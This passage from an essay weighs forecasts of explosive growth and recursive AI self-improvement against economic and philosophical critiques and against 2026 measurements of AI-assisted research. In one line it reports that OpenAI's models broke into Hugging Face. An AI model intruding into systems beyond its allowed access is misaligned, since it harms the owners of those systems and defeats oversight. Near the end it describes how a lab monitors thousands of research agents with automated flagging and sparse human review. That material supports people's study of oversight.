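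The two sides agree about much of the mathematics but disagree, mainly about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks and what evidence to use. Jones and Tonetti rely on the history of American industries, while Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI. A forecast based on history could miss a break with the past, while one based on AI trends requires assuming that progress on software will carry over to work such as building and nursing.

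In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, although it has stayed near 2 per cent a year in the United States for 150 years. He expects weak links to slow the acceleration, and points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist draws a cautious conclusion from the same essay in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the dates Jones and Tonetti assume for automation are too late, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

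Other growth forecasts differ just as widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios ranging from an extra 0.12 per cent a year, based on work by Daron Acemoglu, to the 30 per cent that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by the end of the decade. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that economists are "far from a consensus".

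Past forecasting failures are a reason to distrust any long-term forecast of growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes growth as a race between innovations and bottlenecks that either, or neither, might win. People are unlikely to foresee new bottlenecks, so a model that includes only known ones will tend to favour innovation. But forecasters also fail to foresee some innovations, as Modis did with fracking.

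### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in American statistics for signs of explosive growth. The central question in his model is whether information technology can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour is 1.25, and computers improve by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. For practical purposes, he defines the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year.

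Nordhaus first examined demand. If consumers spent an ever larger share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, those goods would pull up total growth. Across 89 categories of spending between 1929 and 2012, the opposite tended to happen, though the effect was tiny. He then made six tests of supply, with data that end by 2015, before companies had sold any large language models:

1. *Can capital easily replace labour?* An explosion requires an elasticity above 1. The estimates were close to 1, so the result was ambiguous.
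2. *Is productivity growth accelerating?* It had peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014. The result was negative.
3. *Is capital's share of income rising?* It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. The result was positive, but at that pace the share would not reach 80 per cent, where growth takes off in his model, until about 2100.
4. *Is the stock of capital growing ever faster relative to output?* It had slowly fallen. The result was negative.
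5. *Is information technology becoming a larger part of the capital stock?* It was, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers themselves had recently declined. The result was positive, but the trend would take more than a century to reach 80 per cent.
6. *Do the statistics miss rapid progress?* If they did, industries that use computers should show unexplained gains in productivity. Nordhaus found no broad gains of this kind, so the result was negative.

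He concluded that the singularity was not near. The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about when one might start. He got two of his dates by extending a trend in a straight line, although the hypothesis is that the trend will bend upwards. In his own simulation, too, growth appears steady for decades before it takes off. A reply in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, adds that the tests use fairly little data, and that the data are fairly recent.

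Some scenarios would not show up in any such test. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, in which case growth statistics would give no warning.

The slowdown in the second test is central to the work of the economist Robert Gordon. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argued that electricity, running water, the car and other inventions transformed life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that could happen only once, as when houses first got running water. Computers, in Gordon's view, changed a narrower part of life and raised productivity growth only briefly, from the mid-1990s to about 2004. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Salomé Baslandze, who replied that Gordon had overlooked an indirect effect of information technology, which also spreads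 knowledge between industries and shifts activity towards those that can use it. Gordon's history is better at explaining why growth slowed than at showing that it must stay slow, since it cannot rule out another group of inventions as important as the first.

### What the figures show now

The newest American figures can be used to update two of Nordhaus's tests. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter. This was the fastest rise since 2020. But *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) notes that the first estimate was 3.6 per cent and that quarterly figures are volatile. Over the whole year, the increase was 2.4 per cent.

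Since the end of 2019, productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. This is faster than Gordon's slow growth but close to the average since 1947, 2.2 per cent, so Nordhaus's second test still shows no explosion. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, so its growth can rise during a boom in data-centre construction even if technology improves no faster.

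The third test remains positive. Workers received 52.7 per cent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3 per cent is a rough measure of capital's share. If it rose by half a percentage point a year, as in Nordhaus's projection, it would reach 80 per cent in about 65 years, a little before his date of 2100. But a falling labour share can have other causes, such as companies with enough market power to charge high prices.

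### An answer to the charge of mystification

These models avoid part of Vaccari's criticism because economists specify what feeds into what, how strongly, and under which conditions the feedback explodes. Critics can therefore attack or correct a particular step, which they can't do with Vinge's image of humanity sliding towards an edge. For example, the economist Philip Trammell challenged a step in a proof by Aghion and colleagues that growth can explode even if machines do only some tasks. The copy of their chapter on Charles Jones's website now has a margin note that the last step is wrong, with thanks to Trammell for a correct proof.

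The answer is incomplete because some of the most important numbers are assumptions. Jones and Tonetti try several values for the share of tasks that will always need people, to illustrate the possibilities, rather than estimating it. They also assume that the economy always invests 20 per cent of its output, so the model leaves out decisions about whether to build a data centre and who will own it. This simplification is reasonable in a forecast, but it can make growth look like a natural process, which is the view Vaccari criticizes.

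### One quantity for all technology

A follower of Simondon would object to representing technology with a single variable, A. Simondon described separate lines of development, each with its own obstacles and its own point of saturation. Improvements to the fins of an engine and to the screen grid of a radio valve have no common unit in which they could be added. Economists do not measure A directly. They usually subtract the contributions of labour and equipment from the growth of output and attribute the rest to technology, although it also reflects better management and errors in the data. In 1956, the economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a "measure of our ignorance".

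Models with many tasks partly address the objection. Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer is like having several old computers or like giving its user more time. A model with a single productivity term, A, cannot distinguish the two. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer makes machines more productive at tasks computers already do and leaves other tasks unchanged.

Task models in economics define each task by its purpose. Tilling the soil is one task, whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a tractor that steers by satellite. Simondon rejected classifying machines by their purpose. Technically, a tractor has far more in common with a lorry than with an ox. A task model can record that tractors replaced oxen, but it cannot explain what made tractors possible.

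The simplification is harmless when the parts of the total grow at similar rates and somebody needs only the total. A pension fund estimating national income in 2040 does not need to know how engineers make chips. American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year while electricity replaced steam and computers replaced paper files, so for many purposes economists have lost little by ignoring the machines.

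An economy's total growth rate misleads when its parts grow at very different rates and depend on one another. Suppose an economy has two halves, one growing by 50 per cent a year and the other not at all. Total growth is 25 per cent at first. If the two are complements, the price of the fast-growing half's products falls quickly, that half's share of income shrinks, and total growth declines towards zero. Somebody who saw only the first year's total would wrongly predict a boom.

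A single quantity also hides how long each improvement takes. Ord points out that feedback in AI works in rounds, since developers must finish one system before it can help build the next. A finite-time singularity is impossible unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero, however large the gain in each round. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, while developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography might take decades. The smooth equation for A treats all improvement as continuous, so it leaves out details of how people make machines that can change forecasts as well as historical accounts.

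The choice of scale can also create an apparent explosion. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant pace in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord's more extreme example is the average time between a system's errors, which becomes infinite when the system's success rate reaches 100 per cent. National income has a more settled scale, because prices give each product a weight, but nobody has found an equivalent for technology or intelligence.

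Those prices can also make total growth understate how much has changed. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, argues that slow overall growth is compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy, because sectors that become very productive also become cheap and count for less in the total. If perfect software became free tomorrow, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of about 2 per cent, but the change would be much larger for everybody who writes software for a living.

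## Self-improving AI in technical accounts

Software is a small part of the economy, but AI systems run on it. If AI can improve that software, it can speed up its own development long before it changes construction or nursing. Most technical accounts of the singularity are about this narrow feedback loop, which I. J. Good described in 1965.

### From Good to Chalmers

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

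The first step of the argument is sound. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so if it can design something better than any human design, it can design something better than itself. But this does not show how large the improvements will be. If the first redesign made the machine 10 per cent more intelligent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain would never pass about 21 per cent.

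David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
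3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise includes the condition that no obstacle, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the machines, prevents the step. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows for a much slower change than Vinge or Altman expects.

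He defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a physical system that evolution produced without planning, so engineers should eventually be able to match it, by simulating a brain if nothing else works. The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot exceed the human level by improving that method. Programmers who build an AI by training a network, however, can give it more computing power or improve the training.

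The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis rules out the shrinking gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. His argument works for any ability that helps a machine build machines with more of that ability, provided that other important abilities rise with it, so intelligence need not be a single quantity.

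### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect a long acceleration in machine intelligence. Such growth would be extraordinary, he says, so the people who predict it need unusually strong evidence. He thinks the evidence counts against it. Ideas become harder to find, and doubling chip density, for example, takes a growing number of researchers. A process with several stages can run no faster than its slowest stage. Transistors are also approaching physical limits, and the factories that make them cost more with each generation.

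Thorstad adds that increases in computing power produce smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, steady improvements in performance have required exponential growth in computing power. This objection is weaker than the others because, as with Ord's chess ratings, it depends on the scale used to measure performance.

Thorstad is right that a long acceleration needs strong evidence, though it would have a precedent, since world population grew ever faster for thousands of years before it slowed. His points about ideas and slow stages are reasons to expect resistance, but they do not show that it is stronger than the feedback, because the number of AI researchers might grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

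### Does each doubling of effort pay for the next?

In "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson treat the possibility of an intelligence explosion as a question about one number. They accept that ideas become harder to find, and suppose that AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Describing this feedback loop therefore doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

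The number, r, is how many times efficiency, S, doubles when the total research effort so far, R, doubles. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. S is proportional to R^r, and R grows at a rate proportional to S. This gives the same equation as the economists' models of explosive growth, with e equal to 1 − 1/r.

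Researchers estimate r from the history of particular kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found in 2024 that it was about 1.4 for image recognition but about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a follow-up to Davidson's work with Eth, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last. Each would take 11 per cent less time than the last at 1.2, and 39 per cent less at 3.6.

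Davidson and Houlden also assumed that r falls as software approaches its limits. They put the chance at about 60 per cent that, once AI does the research, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one, and at about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. These estimates come from a simulation whose inputs are partly guesses, so they are best read as the careful beliefs of two informed people.

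The kind of work that AI would have to do to improve itself also matters. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on every combination of each year's public data and publicly known designs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used less than a millionth of the computing Meta used for Llama 3.1, so the proportions may differ for large models. If they are similar, an AI that only redesigned networks would miss most of the possible gain. AI can also filter and write training text, but companies still buy books and hire experts for some of it.

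### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power to test new ideas for training models. If research depends equally on workers and on computing for experiments, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI workers raises research effort by only 41 per cent. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than 1, and Davidson and Houlden's middle value is lower than that.

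Davidson has replied that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better and run more of them on small models. This reply works for discoveries that help equally at every model size, but less well for a design like the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing and is easy to underestimate in a small test.

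Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far workers can replace computing in "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, workers could replace computing fairly easily, so scarce chips would not stop the self-improvement loop. Their second model accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading AI models do. In that model, workers and computing were complements, and scarce chips could stop the loop. The data fit both models.

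If chips turn out to be the limit, faster progress will depend on building more of them. Each round of self-improvement will then depend on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and the electricity grid, and will take years.

### How much of the research Claude does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic described its method in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model research and development in August. "Led" means it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. For about 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large parts under close direction, and it did none of the work with full autonomy.

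The 26 per cent was up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company calculated this share. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, such as chat messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation from 0 to 5.

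The jump may exaggerate the change, because a task counts as led by Claude only when Claude does most of it. If Claude did just under that share of many tasks in February and just over it in August, a modest improvement would produce a large rise. It is also awkward that the model graded its own share of the work. Even so, grading alone can't easily explain such a large change in six months.

Other internal measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–25, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, considers the effect on research as a whole, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time and that the other half, spent planning and reading results, is just as necessary. Even if coding took no time, their output would only double. An eightfold rise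 in code would mean that some of it is for ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Surveying the researchers does not settle the matter either. In May, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing. METR also objected that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

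### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic later gave METR much more access. For eleven weeks from August to October, METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the figures in full. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

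METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and it guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

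The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor a year later, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later. If AI assistance were now doubling the pace of research, OpenAI's progress should have sped up again.

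Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This supports nostalgebraist's account of 2024 but does not rule out a second cause in 2026. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first months of Anthropic's acceleration.

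An experiment can separate these causes better than a trend can. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. This is direct evidence that a better model makes one kind of AI research about 1.8 times as fast. However, the task came with a metric to improve, and the pilot did not test choosing what to work on.

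In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because adding AI to a research team adds labor, which speeds up progress whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, the gain fades as ideas become harder to find. To learn whether r is above 1, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating without extra chips once AI does nearly all the work. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next year, which gives the forecast some support but does not establish the value of r.

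### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence is more dramatic. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to be useful. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since February, by 0.156 a year.

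gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary causes could explain most of this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research by people, and used computing power that it had not been able to use before. On this account, the slow years before 2026 and the fast months since have the same cause. The account is plausible, and it predicts that the fall will slow down once OpenAI has caught up.

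Loss also misses part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Conversely, the main capability indices show no jump to match the sudden fall in loss. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence of faster progress at prediction, but not that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

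### Where AI researchers fall short

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees. In October, the two best models averaged 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, but that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

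In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference matters for self-improvement because a researcher who cannot recognize a better result will not build on it. It matters less where a computer can score the result, as with a program's running time. AI may therefore greatly speed up the measurable parts of research while people still choose the direction. The rise from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month suggests these weaknesses may not be permanent.

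### Hui on recursion and content

Yuk Hui called the singularity a myth in 2023 for a technical reason. He distinguishes linear machines from recursive ones. In a linear machine, such as a mechanical watch, each part moves the next in a fixed order, and if one gear fails, the watch stops. A recursive machine uses the results of its operation as new input, so it can adjust to noise and failure. A learning machine also uses its mistakes to improve how it decides.

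Hui uses this distinction against the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined himself in a closed room, following English instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. His answers might fool a Chinese speaker, but he would understand nothing. Hui objects that Searle pictures the computer as an eighteenth-century mechanism, and that present-day machines work differently. But Hui also thinks the feedback in these machines is "purely formal" and so cannot deal with content. He writes that machines could move towards a singularity only by dealing with content.

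Hui does not define "dealing with content". If it means producing work that is right about its subject, AI systems met the condition within about three years. The agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof had to construct a fluid flow that blows up. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, which required them to find out how particular computers worked and what was on them. A defender of Hui might discount the proof because mathematics is the most formal of subjects and a computer checks a proof by its form alone, but that objection does not apply to the break-in.

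"Dealing with content" could instead mean understanding as people do. Whether any machine does this is still an open question, but an intelligence explosion would not depend on it, since a chip or a training method works just as well if its designer understood nothing. So Hui's argument no longer gives a reason to doubt the forecast. He had qualified his claim by writing that the singularity was a myth "so far", and by doubting that a sharp distinction between machine calculation and human judgement could last for long.

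Hui's distinction is still useful for thinking about how AI might improve itself, but recursion alone is not enough for self-improvement. A thermostat, for example, is recursive but does not design better thermostats. Training uses a network's errors to adjust its connections. In an intelligence explosion, by contrast, a finished model would help design a different model, which would then have to be trained and tested on thousands of chips. Hui also thought that learning machines need people to tell them which decisions are right. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from automatic checks instead, although people chose the problems.

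### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to accounts of self-improving AI. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control. In their account, better AI methods have broad effects only after companies turn them into reliable products and people then change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around a small motor for each machine, which took decades.

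Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that greater intelligence always brings greater power. Chance may limit how accurately anyone can forecast elections, for example, and they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people.

In a guide published in September 2025, they clarified that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. That November, they wrote an article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI as strong as the scenario describes would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree mainly about whether that will happen and how quickly.

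Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary life to change more slowly than benchmark scores. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, according to the company, even a self-improving AI could not immediately learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections early.

But slow adoption does not stop the loop inside an AI company, where the people who develop the AI also use it. Anthropic's engineers needed no licence or new factory to let Claude lead a quarter of their research, and they reached that point in six months. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while most hospitals and factories went on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument becomes stronger again if the loop needs more chips, because companies cannot build chip factories and power stations as quickly as they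 adopt a coding tool.

### Which criticisms survive fast progress

The 2026 evidence counts most against the view that machines will always need people at each step. Simondon thought an open machine needs a person to direct it, as an orchestra needs a conductor. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering. One program checks their actions as they work. Another flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further examination, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. People are still in charge, but most of the time no one is following what a particular agent does.

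Like Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, Davidson and Cotra are counterexamples to Vaccari's claim that the singularity narrative makes people lose sight of how machines develop. Because they take an intelligence explosion seriously, they ask what inputs produce each improvement and how much each input contributes. Anthropic's redactions leave the biggest gaps in the public record, and these gaps make it easier for other people to substitute a story for the missing details, though Anthropic itself does not.

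Vaccari's objection to treating technology as a single force with a destination does not depend on how fast AI improves. METR measured a loop that runs through one company's staff, budget and chips. If r is 0.8, the loop will weaken, and if r is 1.4, the loop will strengthen until it reaches some limit. Neither outcome would show that history was always heading there or settle who should own the results. The phrase "AI builds itself" leaves out the people who choose what the next model should be good at and pay to train it. Anthropic uses a similar phrase as a title but states in the text that full self-improvement is "not inevitable".

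METR's estimate includes a cause and a range, and it could be proved wrong, as nostalgebraist's objection shows. A measured feedback loop is therefore not a myth, even if the measurement later turns out to be wrong. People can still turn it into a myth by treating one year of figures from one company as proof of where all technology is going.

The companies' own proposals assume that people can choose the pace of AI development. Pachocki suggests that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss alone. Lorica explains that a company at a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the wait to find better ways to train.
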